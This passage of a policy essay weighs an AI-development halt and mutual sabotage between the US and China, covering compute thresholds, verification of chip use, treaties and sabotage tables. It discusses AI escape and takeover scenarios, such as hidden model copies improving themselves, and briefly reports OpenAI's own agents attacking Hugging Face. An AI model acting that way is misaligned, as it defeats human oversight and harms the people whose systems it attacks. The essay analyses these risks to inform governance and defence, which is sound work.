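A halt becomes harder to arrange as chips spread. Old chips still matter even when new ones vastly outnumber them, because, as Scher and colleagues point out, the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. *AI 2040*'s Plan A expects about 1.5% of chips to stay hidden. If the world's stock grew fourfold in two years (an invented figure), the same 1.5% would contain four times as many chips. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year over those two years, the hidden chips could do 36 times as much.

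Inspectors would also like to trace chips through the few companies that make them, which will be harder if China has its own supply. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that China is ordering few of the American chips it may still buy, as it tries to build its own. He thinks China is probably many years behind, so production may stay concentrated in those few companies for a while. But the export controls that protect America's lead also give China a reason to develop its own supply.

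Secret data centres could also undermine a late halt. Scher and colleagues doubt that any large, state-run ones existed in 2025, but expect governments to see more reason to build them as the strategic importance of superintelligence becomes obvious. The same scare that persuades one leader to sign a treaty might persuade another to build in secret. Even a suspicion could ruin an agreement, because neither side would want to stop while it thought the other was hiding a project.

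The worst case is that somebody has already trained a dangerous model. Training one takes thousands of chips, but the finished model is a file that people can copy and run on far fewer. A ban on new training would not stop them from running the copies. Governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which Scher and colleagues say would take more invasive measures than their draft contains. A late halt might therefore have to restrict models that people already use.

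The problem is even harder if the model can do AI research, because a hidden copy could develop more efficient algorithms, and then the limits on training would fail too.

### How quickly the limits go out of date

Suppose that some dangerous capability takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, which is MIRI's upper limit, and that better algorithms divide this figure by *k* every year. After *t* years it takes 10²⁴/*k*ᵗ. This falls to 10²², below which MIRI's draft requires no monitoring, when *k*ᵗ = 100, which gives

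*t* = ln(100) / ln(*k*), or about 4.6 / ln(*k*).

Scher and colleagues use *k* = 3, from a study of historical trends. Epoch AI has put it at about 6. A MIRI researcher estimates 16 to 60 for catch-up progress, which is how fast it gets cheaper to match what others have already achieved.

The last column below shows how long the training run would take if it started after a two-year wait and ran at full capacity on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored.

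| *k* | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after two years | Time on 16 H100s after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.8 × 10²² | 3 weeks |
| 16 | 1.7 | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 3 days |
| 60 | 1.1 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 5 hours |

If *k* is 3, a government that waits two years still has a margin, though a smaller one. If *k* is 16, the monitoring threshold is already too high when the treaty takes effect. Negotiators could lower it, but each reduction would require inspecting more computers. Scher and colleagues expect that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

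These figures depend on several assumptions, including an arbitrary starting point. If the capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the times in the second column double, to 8.4 years at *k* = 3 and 2.2 years at *k* = 60. But the compute needed would fall to MIRI's upper limit in half that time, and a developer could then apply for permission to do the run.

The formula also assumes steady progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another invention like it, on top of the usual threefold improvement each year, would reduce the 4.2 years to about 2.4, and it might come with little warning.

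The formula also assumes that savings researchers find on large training runs work on small ones, and that they apply to dangerous abilities as well as the ones studied. If either assumption is wrong, the formula is too pessimistic. Finally, it assumes that research continues at its present speed. A halt that restricted research, as MIRI's would, should slow the decline, so most of the damage happens before anyone signs an agreement.

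The estimates of *k* differ by a factor of 20, partly because they measure different things. A project that is catching up can copy the leader, so the higher figures probably fit a secret project better while frontier companies are still releasing models. After a halt, the project would have nothing new to copy, so a lower figure might be more accurate. The time depends on the logarithm of *k*, so the estimates in years differ by less than a factor of four. Even the longest is only about four years, which is not much longer than it took to set up the IAEA.

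### Are the tools ready?

Inspectors would need to find the chips and then check what people are doing with them. Methods for finding them are more advanced. Scher and colleagues would combine existing methods: sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. But the records have gaps. IFP wants the American government to tighten its chip controls, track where American chips are sold, and develop ways for its intelligence agencies to monitor foreign computing power without anyone's permission. The Commerce Department tightened the controls on 16 November, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent chips. That may slow China down, but it doesn't give inspectors a register of where the chips are.

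The tools for checking what chips are doing are much less mature. In 2025, Scher and colleagues described remote attestation, in which a chip reports on its own use, as at an early stage. The owner could get around it by never updating the chip's software. IFP's proposals suggest that not much has changed, since they include building prototypes. IFP recommends a consortium of government and industry to build them, test sites for the hardware, prize competitions, research programmes at two federal agencies, and one data centre that outsiders can fully verify.

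A halt in 2027 would therefore depend mainly on human inspectors in the largest data centres. They might be able to stop the biggest training runs, which would help a lot. But under MIRI's schedule, governments would take up to two years to bring the smallest clusters under monitoring. If *k* is 16 or more, those clusters could become dangerous in the meantime.

Whether there is time to build monitoring equipment after an alarm depends on how soon AI systems take over AI research. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, while in a simple model by METR, AI does over 99% of the research tasks by 2032. Plan A allows a year or two to develop the equipment. If the company leaders are right and work starts with an alarm in 2028, the equipment will be ready in 2029 or 2030, when AI may have been improving itself for a year or more. If the later date is right,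 even a slow start might leave enough time.

IFP proposes preparing now, through 23 measures chosen to be cheap or useful even if the danger never appears. One is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that would lead much of the work. If a company then crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff from the riskiest automated research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. IFP also worries about what politicians would do in a panic without a plan, and cites the recently proposed ban on AI data centres as an example.

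IFP's version of "pacing" is close to being a fallback, with a trigger, an action and a government to take it, but nobody has set the thresholds. It is also much milder than a halt, since IFP says AI might still improve much faster than it does today. The verification equipment would be useful for either pacing or a halt, which is a good reason to fund it before choosing between them.

### The letter and the accord

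The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that by the next day the letter had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories.

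They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. They write that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they want the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they don't want a pause now but want to be able to have one later, with a third party to support it.

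In an emergency, the letter would make a slowdown somewhat easier for a president to defend, because it would be harder to call the idea fringe when the people building the systems had asked for the means to carry it out. The signers could also help inspectors understand what they were looking at. But they made no commitments, and a chief executive who signed in July could still decide that it wasn't yet time to slow down.

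The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed in September. It is voluntary, and according to Amodei it advocates steps across the industry similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. If companies admit such evaluators, the evaluators could confirm within days that an American developer had stopped, and its American competitors might then be willing to stop too. The accord gives China no way to check anything, and the government couldn't use it to force a company that refused, so it would help most with a pause that the companies already wanted.

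### The US–China dialogue

Only the dialogue with China involves both governments that a halt would need. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round in New York in September. Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another exchange in November.

They met again on 18 and 19 November in Shenzhen. Afterwards Bessent announced that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Trump also promised "joint guardrails" on AI, though KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, says the two sides had confirmed the officials' exchange for 27 November. It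 is unclear whether it took place.

The incident channel could be very useful in an emergency. If an American company's AI agents got into a Chinese power grid, Washington could tell Beijing that it wasn't under attack and propose that both countries stop training while they investigated. But much of the channel is still undefined. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks what counts as an incident and who sits at each end of the line.

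The China specialist Paul Triolo adds, in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that both governments would first need rules making their own companies report serious incidents. The lack of such rules is probably the biggest gap, because a government can't use a hotline to pass on a warning it hasn't received, and a company can take weeks to report an incident, as the Medicare breach showed.

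China seems to want fairly concrete terms from the November talks between China and the US. In *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the talks to cover what counts as a severe loss of control. It also wanted them to settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if a side fails to report. Those definitions would begin to specify a trigger for a halt, which most of the published plans lack.

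Neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown interest in a halt. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. In September, China's foreign ministry rejected the American companies' calls to slow down and warned against spreading panic, according to Guancha's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". His forecast is sensible for an ordinary year but less informative about the week after a catastrophe, when the plans expect governments to change their minds.

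MIRI seems right about enforcement, but the people who want to wait seem right about the politics, since governments probably won't sign before they are frightened. Governments can still build the equipment and agree on definitions without signing anything. With the invented numbers from earlier, preparation that raised the late halt's chance of working from 40% to 60% would raise its overall chance of success from 12% to 18%, which is more than ten times the chance of an unprepared attempt today.

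### Rehearsing a halt

Much of the remaining disagreement is about things people could measure. CAISI could choose a fixed set of abilities and pay researchers to reproduce them every six months with as little computation as possible, once with access to stronger models and once without. Within two years, this would give a decent estimate of *k* for both cases. A value near 3 would leave governments some room to wait, while a value above 16 would mean that a treaty had to come very soon or rely on something other than counting FLOP.

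Inspectors need practice as well. IFP's verifiable data centre would be a good place for it, with one team hiding a forbidden training run among ordinary work and another looking for it. The exercise should also measure how long it takes, after an order to stop, to prove that the order has been followed on every chip. If that takes a day, a late halt is at least possible at the sites governments know about, but if it takes three months, a country that kept training could gain a bigger lead than most leaders would be willing to risk.

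The two governments could test their channel in the same way. One would send an invented report of an escaped model, without warning the people on duty, and time how long the other took to reach someone authorised to switch off a data centre.

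## Would sabotage stop a rival's project?

If no halt is in place when a country begins building a superintelligence, its rivals can still try to sabotage the project. Two plans that differ on almost everything else both include this option. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on sabotage from the start, and Article XII of MIRI's draft agreement allows it when milder measures haven't worked.

The politics of an attack would be different under MAIM and Article XII, though the attacks might look identical to the people in the data centre. Under MAIM, China attacks an American project because it fears America, and America has promised China nothing. Under Article XII, both countries have signed a treaty that defines a forbidden project, and both have promised not to retaliate against a justified attack. That should make an attack easier to defend in public and harder to mistake for the start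 of a war. Most of this advantage disappears against a country that never signed, but the attackers have still stopped their own projects, so the target can't easily accuse them of cheating their way into the lead.

Oscar Delaney of IAPS splits the case for MAIM into three steps and gives each a probability, with America as the leader and China as the attacker:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if America alone gets superintelligence (about 70%).
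2. If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If so, America backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these figures gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. They also imply a 17% chance that China's attacks do serious damage but America carries on, the outcome most likely to lead to a war. In the other 58% of cases, China doesn't see the danger, doesn't attack or doesn't do serious damage.

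These are one researcher's rough judgements. The steps affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects America to hit back. The second step also covers both whether China would try and whether it would succeed, and only the question of success matters to a government that has already decided to attack.

### Can anybody see the project?

A frontier data centre is hard to hide, but outsiders can't easily tell what its chips are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies would concentrate on chips, computing power and data centres, although new algorithms and more efficient use of data could matter just as much. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

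A government could misjudge a rival's project in two ways. It might see China stockpiling chips and attack, when China was only planning a national cloud service. Or it might miss an important new design and do nothing until China had superintelligence. The second mistake could be irreversible, so each side would be tempted to attack on weak evidence and would know that the other was tempted too.

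Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspectors, which would improve visibility for everyone. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay published as one author's opinion, calls this circular. A state needs a convincing threat to get inspectors in, but the threat isn't convincing while the state can't tell whether its rival has crossed the line.

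The reasoning isn't entirely circular, because spies do see something, and a strong suspicion might be enough to demand an inspection. But the reply mostly shows that MAIM didn't create the problem, and a president with a doubtful intelligence report still has to decide whether to order an attack.

AI Frontiers argues that the problem is also worse for America than for China, because American companies protect their secrets badly and China's government faces fewer limits on watching people at home. America might therefore be the only country that anyone could reliably deter. Under MIRI's agreement, inspectors and chip records would help reduce this imbalance, at least among members.

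### Is there a clear line to cross?

The clearest red line that Hendrycks and colleagues propose is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all of the AI research. But companies will probably reach that point gradually. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast this with a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. If AI systems are doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, as its leaders expect, a foreign analyst would struggle to identify the month in which that fraction crossed the red line.

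MIRI's essay adds that a company can approach the line without aiming for it. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. Developers can also improve a model considerably after training it, so one that seemed acceptable when spies first assessed it might no longer be acceptable a few months later.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the power grid. IAPS gives the example of Russian aircraft entering NATO airspace. Nobody knows exactly what a pilot would have to do to get shot down, but Russia would probably send more planes if it knew NATO would never fire.

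This answer is decent for extreme cases but works less well for small steps, because the two sides have no shared scale for judging automated research. With incursions into airspace, they can at least agree that a jet 50 miles inside Poland is worse than a jet one mile inside. Hendrycks and Khoja want continuing talks between governments to clarify what each will tolerate, and these might eventually produce a similar scale for automated research.

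MIRI's essay proposes drawing the line much earlier, at advanced chip manufacturing or at the concentration of chips in data centres. MIRI's later draft agreement similarly limits training and unmonitored clusters. Violations of an early line are easier to detect and leave more time to respond. But an early line is harder to enforce by violence, because most people would see it as aggression to bomb a data centre over what it might train in three years. A treaty helps a lot, because the target has already agreed that crossing the line justifies a response.

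### How long would the damage last?

In its essay, MIRI expects sabotage to delay AI development but not prevent it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice any tampering and restore the last good copy. Even Stuxnet, the worm that Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. AI chips are in many places and have different owners, who could limit an attack by switching off their machines.

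The essay also describes tabletop exercises its author took part in, where players act for the United States and China. The two sides often sabotage each other's projects in secret, and both continue a bit more slowly. The author had never seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stop AI development altogether, but acknowledges that this is a small sample.

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, go further and say the threat of sabotage is not credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. But an attacker probably wouldn't need to hit that many, because interrupting one project doesn't require destroying a whole industry, and IAPS notes that computing power is still very centralised.

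IAPS also describes damage that a developer couldn't repair from a backup. China could insert malicious code into an American model, or just claim that it had. The Pentagon might then not trust the model with anything important, even if the claim was false.

There is now some evidence from a real war. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain by landing nearby (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged buildings and cut power. Christian's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (2026) explains that the usual backup arrangements failed because Iran damaged several sites at once. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reports that on 30 April, almost two months after the strikes, Amazon still expected repairs to take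 several more months.

So a few strikes can probably put a data centre out of action for about half a year. The delay to a frontier developer might be shorter, since it might move the work to another large data centre. Also, neither the Emirates nor Bahrain is a nuclear power.

### Would the victim back down?

Hendrycks and Khoja quote the RAND researchers' argument against MAIM as a deterrent. A state loses its project whether it halts the project itself or its rivals sabotage it. If the two losses are about equal, the state may as well keep going and hope that the sabotage fails.

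But the comparison doesn't account for the fact that the rival would also have to halt its project if the threat were mutual, or that racing could lead to war. The RAND argument is strongest when a government doesn't believe its rivals will hold back, because it would then rather gamble than wait to be dominated.

To deter a government like that, an attacker would have to threaten something worse than the loss of a project. MIRI's essay calls this a move from denial, which makes the project fail, to punishment, which makes the country suffer whether or not the project fails. Punishment can deter a more determined rival, but it's also more likely to lead to war.

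The victim of sabotage can also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a 2018 American nuclear policy document left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same threat as evidence that vague red lines can deter attacks. But if fear of nuclear retaliation stops China from attacking America's power grid, it might also stop China from attacking America's data centres. MAIM works only if China is willing to attack and America is too cautious to respond, yet it also assumes that each is ready to attack the other.

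Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage would be self-defence, because a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war. They expect opinion to shift as governments understand the stakes. In September 2025, they compared MAIM to America's ongoing pre-emptive efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is less reassuring now, because six months later American and Israeli forces were bombing Tehran, while Iran, a far weaker country than China, was hitting data centres in neighbouring countries.

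RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* suggests that states might choose sabotage even though it leaves them worse off. In its model, the United States and China begin in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The paper then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the situation less stable. The model therefore supports the prediction in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals will sabotage each other, but counts against the hope that sabotage will keep the peace.

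Other researchers at RAND would rather make attacks pointless. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to protect them by hiding, dispersing and hardening them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making the AI industry more resilient over restricting progress. A country can't really combine this with MAIM, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable. A country that followed RAND's advice would be safer from attack, but nobody could stop its own project if it became reckless.

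### Is there enough time?

The critics disagree about whether AI will improve too quickly or too slowly for sabotage. MIRI's essay says waiting until companies use automated researchers leaves almost no margin for error, because recursive self-improvement might finish before anyone could respond. AI Frontiers cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "fast takeoff" that lasts minutes, hours or days.

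Mazarr, by contrast, thinks superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. Scientific discoveries would still need testing and new weapons would still need factories, so no single month would give one country control over the rest. If he is right, a rival would never have a good enough reason to attack.

MAIM works best if takeoff is neither very fast nor very slow. IAPS explains that a very fast takeoff would catch China by surprise, while a very slow one might never give America a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months to years, which would be about right. But in that time, a government has to detect the recursion, believe the evidence, choose a response and carry it out. OpenAI took 12 days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and foreign spies would be unlikely to do much better.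 A recursion of two or three months would leave little time for an escalation that starts with small warnings.

### A training run at the halfway point

Imagine that American spies discover a Chinese training run that began two months ago and needs another two. They think the finished model could take over most AI research. (All the figures in this example are invented, unless a source is given.)

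The president would first want to know whether the model is really that dangerous. Electricity use might reveal the size of the training run, but even the developers can't be sure what the model will be able to do. The president would also need to know how much other computing power China could switch to the project, whether copies of the half-trained model exist elsewhere, and how China would respond.

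America could secretly try to corrupt the training. If the company noticed after two weeks, it could return to a copy from before the attack. It would lose those two weeks and perhaps a few more while it looked for the cause. The delay would be longer only if nobody noticed, or if America could repeat the attack.

Destroying chips would delay the project more. If a share *s* of China's usable computing power survives, the remaining two months of work would take 2/*s* months. The table shows the resulting delay, assuming that a copy of the half-trained model survives and that China uses all its remaining chips for the project.

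| Computing power that survives | Delay if China can't replace the chips | Delay if it replaces all of them after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 months | 2 months |
| 25% | 6 months | 4.5 months |
| 10% | 18 months | 5.4 months |
| None | Until it gets new chips | 6 months |

To reach Delaney's standard of a six-month delay, America would have to destroy three quarters of the computing power China could use and stop China from replacing it. If China could replace everything within six months, even destroying all of it would gain only those six months. Past a certain point, keeping new chips out of China matters more than hitting more data centres. Export controls might achieve more than a second wave of missiles and are much less likely to start a war.

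Whether the half-trained model survives matters little. If China lost every chip and every copy, it would have to rebuild and then restart the four-month run. But its researchers would still know how to do it, and they could keep improving their methods in the meantime. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the whole run would take about 2.3 months after a six-month break, barely longer than finishing the old one would have taken, though progress might be slower without chips for experiments. America couldn't destroy the researchers' knowledge without assassinating them, which IAPS includes in its list of possible attacks.

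If China sabotaged an American project, a six-month delay would bring China almost level, because American companies are roughly seven months ahead. This might satisfy a Chinese government that mainly feared American dominance. It would do much less for anyone who feared misaligned AI, because two countries would then be racing at the frontier. IAPS thinks China would probably accept limits on its own projects in return for an American slowdown, since a government frightened enough to attack should also be frightened enough to stop its own work. If that is right, the attack might lead to a deal; otherwise it would only change the two countries' relative positions in the race.

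### Making the threat and carrying it out

Sabotage could be a useful deterrent even if it wouldn't work very well. A government deciding whether to spend hundreds of billions on a bid for superintelligence doesn't know how much of the project would survive, and MIRI's essay accepts that a high chance of losing it all might deter a cautious leadership. This is a reason to expect somewhat slower and more careful projects, but not to expect the threat to keep working for decades, particularly once one side believes it has found a way to hide its project.

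Sabotage is less likely to work as a fallback than as a threat, because a state would carry it out only against rivals that the threat had failed to deter. Those rivals are the most likely to have hidden their data centres, stored spare chips and prepared to retaliate, so their projects would be harder to stop than average. A successful attack would delay a project by a few months, or perhaps by a year or more if the attackers also control the supply of chips. That delay could be very valuable if inspectors were ready to go in or alignment researchers were close to a solution, but without a plan for using the time, it would not justify the risk of a nuclear war.

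This makes sabotage more likely to work under MIRI's proposed treaty than between rivals with no agreement, because members of a working treaty would already have chip records, inspectors and a common limit on training. Nobody has signed the treaty, but a government can still copy parts of it by tracking chips and telling its rivals early which projects it would consider intolerable.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends a scenario exercise on when and how America might act to keep China from building AGI. It also advises preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. That advice covers a case that *Superintelligence Strategy* leaves open, in which the rival finishes its project. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM counts stealing a model as a kind of sabotage because it narrows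 the gap between the two countries. But if the model is misaligned, stealing it would leave both countries with a misaligned model.

The exercise would be more informative if the players had real figures for how quickly a developer could recover and how accurately an intelligence agency could judge its progress. A frontier developer could rehearse losing its largest data centre without warning and record how long it took to resume training elsewhere. An intelligence agency could study a willing American company from the outside, estimate how much of its AI research was automated, and compare the estimate with the company's records. If the developer resumed training within two weeks, a single strike would hardly be worth the risk. If the agency couldn't tell a company that had automated a third of its research from one that had automated all of it, governments would need a threshold for acting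 that they could detect much earlier.
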